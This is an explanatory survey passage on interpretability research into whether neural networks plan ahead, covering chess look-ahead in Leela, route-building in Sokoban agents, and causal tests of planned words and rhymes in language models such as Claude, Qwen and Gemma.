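They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying them at the follow-up square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they excluded the follow-up square, the changed square and the current move's landing square, and took the most damaging of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. Copying activations at that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

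The information at h4 has to reach g6 to affect the current move. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, often carries it there. This head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights in each position. Setting only the weight with which g6 reads from h4 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all the other weights to zero lowered the log odds much less.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the follow-up move. Their attention matches the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the team blocked the rook heads from moving information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

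Finally, the team trained a probe to find the follow-up square, given the current move:

P(y) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_g + c)

Here h_g is the activation at the current move's landing square, h_y is the activation at a candidate square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe alone doesn't explain the accuracy.

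### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's next two moves after the follow-up. Patching the landing square of the first of these moves had a clear effect in many puzzles. For the second, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The look-ahead therefore seems to fade after about three of the player's future moves.

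Look-ahead also depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines without checkmate. Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's move. In those puzzles, disabling the one selected weight in L12H12 did less damage than disabling the other 4,095.

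Cruz also looked for positions in which Leela split its probability mainly between two moves, each with its own clear follow-up. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. We would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead, although the effects were smaller than in the single-line tests.

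### How a Sokoban agent builds a route

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues introduced a network for games like this in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It learns from rewards, without a simulator for trying out moves in advance.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction it will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given the board itself, even when they were given the activations at only one square.

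When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed routes from boxes to targets. During the first few steps of a level, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. These observations come from selected examples, but later work explained how the network produces such routes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plan can be read directly from the network's hidden state, without a probe. The hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In a "box right" channel, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers identified 59 "path channels" that hold planned paths. Erasing the values these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share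 of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%.

The network extends these paths with small grids of weights called kernels, which it applies at every square. Take a simplified corridor with a box on square 1 and its target on square 7. The box must go right from squares 1 to 6:

| Update | Squares marked "push right" |
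|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 6 |
| After one | 1, 2 and 5, 6 |
| After two | 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 |

One kernel extends the path forward from the box, another extends it backward from the target, and the two parts meet. Kernels for turns have smaller weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

Walls produce negative numbers, which the same kernels spread back along the path. This erases the dead end and lets another route develop. When the researchers made the negative numbers at one wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. In a larger test on cases from 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for imminent ones. If there are two complete routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

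On this account, the network usually takes the shortest route only because a short route tends to connect first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues designed a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote all but two squares of each route into the hidden state. The network chose the longer route. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four networks trained from other random starting points.

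### Editing the route and adding time

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the plans that their probes read. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. At each square they wanted to edit, they added a vector from the probe to the network's activation:

g′ = g + w

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The agent then had to work out the rest of the long route itself. Edits in the network's third layer had these success rates:

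| Planned route | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's movement | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's movement | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Simply confusing the agent wasn't enough.

The network also benefits from extra computation before it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the solve rate rises by 4.7% if the network processes the first view of a level ten times. When Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, the plans they read from it predicted its later moves more accurately. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when probes could read its plans well.

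*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) suggests that the extra time lets the network finish a plan before it makes an irreversible push. But the benefit didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the level, so the network probably doesn't search the way A* does.

### Recurrent and layered networks

These Sokoban agents are recurrent convolutional networks, not transformers. They run their three layers three times per move and carry their hidden state from one move to the next, so a single kernel can extend a path repeatedly.

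A standard transformer can't reuse a layer within a forward pass, so Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model had to learn five separate deduction heads. A recurrent network could in principle learn the deduction step once and repeat it.

| | Sokoban agent | Leela's policy network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reused at every repetition | Different in each layer | Different in each layer |
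| Kept for the next move or token | Hidden state | Nothing | The text so far and the activations at earlier tokens |
| Way to get more steps in sequence | More repetitions | A deeper network or outside search | More written tokens |

A language model's stored activations don't remove this limit. When a layer reads from an earlier token, it can use only what the layers below it computed there. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only through a generated token.

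A layered network can still apply one circuit in many places at once. Cruz found signs of this in the head L12H12, which responded to similar patterns of landing squares whether they came earlier or later in the line of moves. Some sequences didn't fit, so the head isn't a general look-ahead mechanism. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that uses a ResNet, which isn't recurrent, so recurrence may make planning easier without being necessary for it.

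### Could the networks have memorised tactics?

Leela might have learned a pattern such as "give up the knight if the pawn must take it and a rook can reach the edge". A probe could then find h4, because positions that fit the pattern usually lead there. Patching h4 could also worsen Leela's choice of move, because the pattern includes that square.

The interventions make a simple version of this explanation less likely. The network uses information about what a rook could do from h4 while the rook is still elsewhere, and passes that information to the square of the current move. Still, a collection of learned tactics could include such steps, and the importance of sacrifices and checkmates suggests some specialisation. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

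The Sokoban evidence is much harder to explain by memorised routes. The kernels apply one local rule at every square, and researchers could predict what would happen when they changed its inputs. The rule also works on boards larger than any in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 10-by-10 boards, and it could solve a zigzag level up to 15 by 15. In larger versions, the path faded before it was complete. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. (The team had to replace the part of the network that chooses the action, because it accepts only one board size.)

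The network still has some learned preferences. Small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level can alter the route it chooses, and the team can't yet explain when it switches from one box to another.

### Look-ahead that the network overrules

Look-ahead and learned preferences can also conflict. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. They selected puzzles by nearly the same rules as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

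The look-ahead was still present in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up square produced the same pattern of effects, but somewhat smaller, and probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87% of the correct lines involved a sacrifice.

To test whether this preference was to blame, the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Some of these solutions may come from more aggressive play, which puzzles often reward, rather than from recovering a move the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The higher rate for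 forgotten puzzles supports the researchers' explanation, but the gain on the others suggests that greater aggression also contributed.

### What carries over to language models

The chess results show that a transformer can learn to use a future step in choosing the present one without being designed to, but they don't show how often language models do this. Leela was trained to imitate the results of a search program, and the Sokoban agents were rewarded for solving levels, so training strongly favored look-ahead in both. Training to predict ordinary text may favor it less often.

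The test methods carry over to language models better than the circuits do. Researchers can choose cases that a weaker model fails, change the representation of a future step and check whether the present step changes too. Sandmann and colleagues' result is a reason to include cases the model gets wrong, since a plan may be present even if the output doesn't follow it. They cite a similar finding in language models given prompts with false examples, where middle layers contained the right answer but late layers replaced it.

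These tests are harder to set up for language. A future word has no obvious location comparable to a chess move's landing square or a Sokoban route's place on the board, and many different words might be acceptable. Researchers therefore need tasks that narrow the choice, such as completing a rhyme, and they have to find where in the text the model stores the word.

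## Reading future words from a language model's activations

Researchers usually look for planned words in a language model by trying to predict later text from the activations at one position. They often succeed, and some have taken this as evidence of planning. Whether it is evidence depends on what planning means and on what else could make later text predictable from those activations.

### Definitions of latent planning

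Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, use the loosest definition of planning, under which a model plans a paragraph if a decoder can recover information about the paragraph from activations computed before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex decoder might infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that a decoder's failure wouldn't rule out a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a specific word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to produce text that leads up to that word or concept and fits it.

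The second condition rules out an early representation of "Austin" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". That representation may cause the later answer, but producing "is" doesn't depend on it, so the model has computed the answer early without preparing for it.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns similar ideas into a test that is mostly automatic. While the model predicts its next token, a feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria:

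- **Future-token encoding:** applying the unembedding to the feature's direction puts the later word among the highest-scoring tokens.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting that direction changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and the later word disappears from the output.

In one example, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, writes code to sort a list by the second element of each entry. It writes "sorted(marks" and then a comma, which allows it to add an instruction to sort by element "1" (the second element, since programmers count from zero). A feature already promotes "1" when the model predicts the comma. If researchers suppress this feature, the model closes the bracket instead of adding the comma, and never writes the "1".

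The model counts as improvising if a feature encodes a later word but affects the output only just before that word. The result is inconclusive if the word was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the output nonsensical.

The two causal definitions differ slightly. Hanna and Ameisen require a lead-up that suits the later word, while precursor influence requires only that the lead-up change, which could happen because the intervention disrupted the sentence. Taken literally, precursor influence also excludes "an accountant", one of Hanna and Ameisen's clearest cases, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" to change.

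Ma and Rui distinguish whether a probe can read a coming word from whether the model uses it. They call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming word much better at its position than at others. They call a position a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activation there with one from a text with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. The second label corresponds to Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, since it doesn't require the words before the rhyme to change.

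### Decoding the next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single activation reveals about the next few tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The activation at "in" must help the model predict "New", but it might also reveal "York".

The simplest method was a linear probe. The second moved the activation into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there, to see whether it still wrote "New York City". The third used an artificial ten-token prompt, trained to bring out as much of the information as possible. It worked best, recovering upcoming tokens with just over 48% accuracy in the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

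These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary text, because the team used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy on the token after that depended heavily on the model's confidence in the next token, since "York", for example, is easy to guess once "New" is nearly certain. Accuracy was 26% when the model gave the next token a probability below 30%, and 95% when that probability was above 90%.

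Ma and Rui tested how far ahead linear probes can predict a model's text from its activations. They had three models continue 1,200 samples of general text and trained the probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. The baseline predicted tokens from their overall frequency alone. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they were no better than the baseline at any layer of any model.

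### Decoding whole paragraphs

A model might represent what the next paragraph is about without representing its exact words. Pochinkov and colleagues looked for this information in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the blank line between paragraphs. They used two decoders. The first copied these activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model generate text. The second used a linear map to convert the activations into the format of a separate text-encoding model, which turned them into text.

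To put the results on a meaningful scale, the team also gave the model an empty prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They measured how similar each result was to the original paragraph:

| What the writer had | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations, copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, converted by a linear map | 0.55 |
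| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations therefore carried about as much information as five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map got the general subject at least roughly right 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the copied activations. But it matched the original in moderate detail only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for copying.

The baseline was given no context, so some of the decoders' advantage may come from detecting the document's topic, which usually carries over into the next paragraph. A fairer baseline would predict the next paragraph from the previous one.

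The team found little sign of preparation over longer distances. When they tried to decode an outline of the whole response before the model had begun to write, they often recovered the subject but rarely any details. They also studied Gemma-2-9B on 20 pairs of paragraphs about different topics. Text decoded from tokens before the break had an average similarity to the second paragraph of only 0.12, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break. This suggests that the model starts preparing the next paragraph only when it reaches the break.

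### Planning horizons and unused routes

A trained decoder can learn part of the task itself, so its accuracy is an unreliable guide to what the model represents. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how much information two sets of activations share. They trained a network to compress each set into one of a limited number of codes, then counted how often the codes occurred together. From these counts, they calculated the mutual information:

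I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If A and B each have two equally common codes, their mutual information is 1 bit when A's code always reveals B's and zero when the codes are unrelated. Compression discards detail, so the team only compared values within an experiment and didn't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

Researchers measured the planning horizon, or how far ahead a model prepares, by comparing how much information the prompt's activations share with the final-layer activation behind each later token. They trained small transformers on two kinds of task. On strings that followed an artificial grammar, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

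The second task was to find a route through a network of numbered nodes, given a list of connections. On routes with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt activations shared more information with the second node than with the first. The information didn't steadily decline in this task, so the horizon depends on what the task demands. The team suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal, where the list of connections leaves less uncertainty.

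The team also asked whether a model represents correct answers that it doesn't give. Each route problem had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. On short problems that the ordinarily trained model solved, its activations on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't use as with the decoy. On longer problems, the ratio was 1.45. Training the model to predict several tokens at once changed these ratios to 6.3 and 1.8.

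The model therefore seems to separate valid routes from the decoy before it starts to answer. Mutual information can't show whether the model also compares the two valid routes and then chooses one because, like a probe's accuracy, it measures association without changing anything in the model.

### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain how later text could be readable from a model's activations without the model planning ahead. Features that help the model predict the next token may also happen to help with later ones, as a representation of New York helps with both "New" and "York". They call such features breadcrumbs. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next token.

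Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching because later positions read the activations at earlier ones. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∇_i ℓ_j

where ℓ_j is the prediction error at position j and ∇_i measures how that error depends on the weights as used at position i. The terms with j > i reward computation at one position for helping at a later one.

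Wu and colleagues trained a model without those terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but training never adjusts the computation there to help later predictions. They call the difference in loss between the myopic model and an ordinary one the myopia gap. A large gap means that pre-caching matters.

They first tried this on an artificial task that strongly rewards preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and had to output either x or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is difficult, but a model can compute one at each position and add them up later. The sine of the current number is useless for the current output, so storing it is pre-caching. Probes found this sine in the ordinary model after the first layer. When 30% of positions required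 the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. The team trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch in three ways:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 (5.33 − 3.28) and the myopic model's by 1.93, so breadcrumbs alone provided 94% of the benefit. But the texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for preparation over longer distances.

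Pre-caching may matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic fine-tuning widened as models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had all been trained in the ordinary way before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well a large model would do if it were trained myopically from the start. The models were also much smaller than today's leading models.

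Multiplication gave clearer evidence of preparation. Padding the inputs with extra zeros improved the ordinary GPT-2 model, which reached 99% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers, but reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model apparently learned to use the positions of the zeros for calculations it would need later.

Whether a model is leaving breadcrumbs or pre-caching doesn't determine whether it plans. A representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as its next token, so even myopic training could produce it, yet this representation meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The model that stored sines was pre-caching, but it hadn't selected any future output to work towards.

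### A rhyme that is readable before the line begins

Rhyming couplets make a better test because the end of the first line restricts a word that comes much later. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". Ma and Rui gave models the first lines of 1,200 couplets and let them write the second lines. They then trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the final word, and tested the probes on the other 200.

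The rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average. At that distance, the probes on general text had done no better than word frequencies, but the couplet probes at the line break did far better. They also outperformed probes at positions within the second line, even though those were closer to the rhyme. On general text, words were always easier to predict from closer positions.

This concentration of information at the line break was stronger in larger models. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the next token rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters had no clear gap, but the largest model in each family had one.

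The general-text control shows that probes can't routinely predict words eight tokens ahead from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the models had planned their rhymes. Few words rhyme with "fright", and a probe can learn from its training examples that "night" is a common choice. If the probe then detects "fright" in the activations at the line break, it can predict "night" even if those activations don't represent "night".

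### Why readable information may go unused

Ma and Rui raise the related possibility that attention carries information about "fright" to the line break, but later computation doesn't use the information stored there. The model could write most of the second line, then attend back to "fright" when it has to produce the rhyme. Their patching results fit this explanation for most of the models, but not for Gemma-3-27B.

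Hanna and Ameisen found the same mismatch in stories. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Following an earlier study that treated successful probing as planning, they trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. The probe worked fairly well on some models, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) across nearly all layers of Llama-3-8B.

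They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, it should have switched to the other animal. It switched to that animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The choice might be stored at other positions, which they didn't replace. But the sentences showed little sign that the model had prepared for a particular animal. One described a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

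The same caution applies when the J-lens lists a word that the model will say later.

### Designing a fair test

These results suggest a procedure for testing whether a model plans:

1. Choose a task in which the later word affects the words before it, as "accountant" affects "an". Leave out cases where the later word already appears in the prompt.
2. Before running the test, write down which position should hold the plan and what change in the lead-up would count as evidence.
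3. Compare the probe with word frequencies and with a predictor that sees only the text so far. For rhymes, also try the same first line in a prompt that doesn't ask for verse, and test the probe on line endings that were absent from its training data.
4. If the probe beats these baselines, replace the representation with one for a different word that would fit equally well. Make random changes of the same size as a control.
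5. Check whether the new word appears and whether the model has changed the lead-up to suit it. If only the final word changes, the model meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition but not their second.

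## Changing the planned word: causal tests in language models

Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line before it selected a rhyme. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues changed its representation of "rabbit" before it had written any of that line. Several groups have since run similar experiments on open models, with mixed results.

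### Rewriting a line in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "it". At that line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the next line by promoting features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison as well as the word "rabbit". The team then suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing this at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

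In a larger test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, its line ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit". Some other lines fit the new word less well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote that the bot "tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure is based only on final words, so we don't know how often the rest of the line suited the new ending.

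The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some of the features.

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to swap "light" and "fight" as the planned rhyme, which also changed the words before it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on how a transcoder divides up the activations.

### From "accountant" to "an"

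A line of verse can lead to its last word in many ways, so it is hard to judge whether the model has prepared for that word. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which the preparation is a single word, such as the "an" before "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 105 required "an". A model that always produced "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

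Every model chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes did, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% of the cases that needed "an" right.

A second task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct, while the 4-billion model scored just below chance. The smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number, but the 14-billion model often gave a number that agreed with the verb.

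Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to trace how the "accountant" features lead to "an". These features activate others that promote "acc", the beginning of the noun, and those activate features that promote "an". The planning features seemed simply to represent the word, rather than being specific to planning.

The team then identified planning features automatically and changed them in two ways:

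- **Ablation:** on prompts that a model had got right, they set the features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell when it was "an" but hardly changed when it was "a".
- **Boosting:** on prompts that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Boosting the same number of random features didn't help.

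"A" is much more common than "an", so a model can choose "a" by default and needs the planned word mainly to choose "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether boosting "accountant" could raise the score of "an" directly, without the model reasoning back from the noun. This could happen if the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the one that the unembedding uses to score "an". They boosted the planning features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

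Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that begins with "an". The researchers reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar planning features. In that task, too, ablating the features reduced the probability of "is" and boosting them raised it.

The smaller models seem to have part of the mechanism. The 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer active planning features when they failed to output "an" than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, so its errors probably have another cause.

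The results were weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the team found few planning features to change. The results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread". The choice of measure word depends on the noun. On ten sentences, the researchers replaced one planned noun's features with another's. This produced the expected measure word between 20% and 52% of the time, with better results in larger models.

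### Couplets in Qwen

To choose "an", a model only has to anticipate the word after it. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets, generated with a larger Qwen model to avoid memorised verse. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a full rhyme, or 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

The circuit behind these rhymes acts mostly near the end of the second line. There, "near end of line" features make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and copy features for its sound, which then promote a rhyming word. When the researchers activated the "near end of line" features after only three tokens of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens earlier than usual. Suppressing these features in the same models cut the rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets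 that they had previously rhymed.

The team also changed the planned rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its sound and boosted those for a different one. The 14-billion model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, and in the 8-billion and 14-billion models they changed more than they did under random sampling alone.

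The new words in a line don't necessarily lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the old and new versions of the second line and had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new version to set up that rhyme, the rhyme should have been easier to produce from it, but the version made almost no difference. The models carried the rhyme forward to the end of the line, but there was no clear evidence that they built the rest of the line around it.

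In a small minority of couplets, however, features for a specific word were active shortly before that word appeared, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". The team boosted these features while models continued fragments of children's stories. They looked for outputs that contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to suit it. One successful output gave a character "a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of outputs met all three conditions.

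This is a demanding test because nothing in the stories called for those words. The results also depended on how strongly the researchers boosted the features, since too strong a boost made the model output the word where it made no sense. Still, larger models produced a larger share of coherent outputs with suitable preparation for the word.

### The handoff in Gemma

In Claude, the planned word was represented at the line break. Ma and Rui tested whether this was also true in open models by replacing activations at either the line break or the last word of the first line. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". When they copied activations from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, a model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

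In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing the activation at the line break began to work at about that depth and was most effective at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

No other model they tested showed one. They also replaced the activations in all layers at once, which produced the new rhyme at these rates:

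| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The team then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Changing any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how much they attended from the line break to the last word. Changing the top three together did almost nothing, but changing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

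For a stricter test, they used path patching to change only what those five heads, in layers 28 and 30, read from the last word. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole activation. Random sets of heads had no effect, and adding more heads to the five reduced the success rate, to 32% with fifteen heads.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiments used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The location of the handoff is better established, because a separate steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts also found one around layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B. That experiment found no handoff in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

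These experiments measured only whether the final word rhymed. The five pairs of prompts also supplied the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model couldn't change how the line began. The handoff shows where Gemma keeps the rhyme, but we need other evidence to tell whether the rhyme affects the rest of the line.

### Does relying on the last word rule out planning?

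A model that keeps no usable copy of the rhyme at the line break might still plan, because its attention heads can read the last word of the first line at any time while it writes the second. The model is improvising if they read that word only at the end of the second line. If they read it earlier and its sound affects which phrases the model chooses, the model is planning, and the plan is stored at that word.

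If we replace the activation at the last word and look only at the rhyme, we can't tell these cases apart. The replacement is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested the words before the rhyme in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models from one rhyme to another by adding a vector at a single token:

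v = 1.5 × (average activation for new rhyme − average activation for old rhyme)

Each average came from 85 first lines. Steering at the last word worked in every model, though less well in some of the models that rhymed worst. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with the handoff that Ma and Rui found in that model.

Maar and colleagues then tested whether the model chooses the earlier words of a line to prepare for its rhyme. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the model's second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", and asked the model to complete what was left. The prompt no longer gave any reason to rhyme with "brick", but if the model had written the line to lead towards that sound, it should still choose a rhyming word more often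 than chance would predict.

All the models did, even for lines written under steering, where the remaining words led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. A shared topic can't easily explain this, because steering changed the rhyme but not the text of the first line. This is good evidence that models without a handoff can still prepare for a rhyme.

This result seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding in Qwen, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. In the Qwen test, the researchers were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small advantage from better preparation. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so even slight preparation would show.

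Their test could also detect preparation that starts very late. A model that selects "night" just before writing "in the" would pass, even if it had produced all the earlier words without planning the rhyme. In some cases the effect begins much earlier. Steering Gemma3 27B towards a new rhyme changed the most likely second word of one line, after "Now", from "it" to "all".

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads help explain how a stored rhyme affects the second line of a couplet. They read the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but contribute significantly only at certain points, usually towards the end. At one such point, the model was about to write "every trick", but steering made it favour "sun and rain". Across four couplets, changing only those two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on such choices.

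Even Gemma3 27B doesn't need the line break, because it can also get the rhyme from the last word. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only one of these, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, although it prepared best with both available. When they blocked both, it could no longer rhyme well. Most of the other models seem to manage with the last word.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

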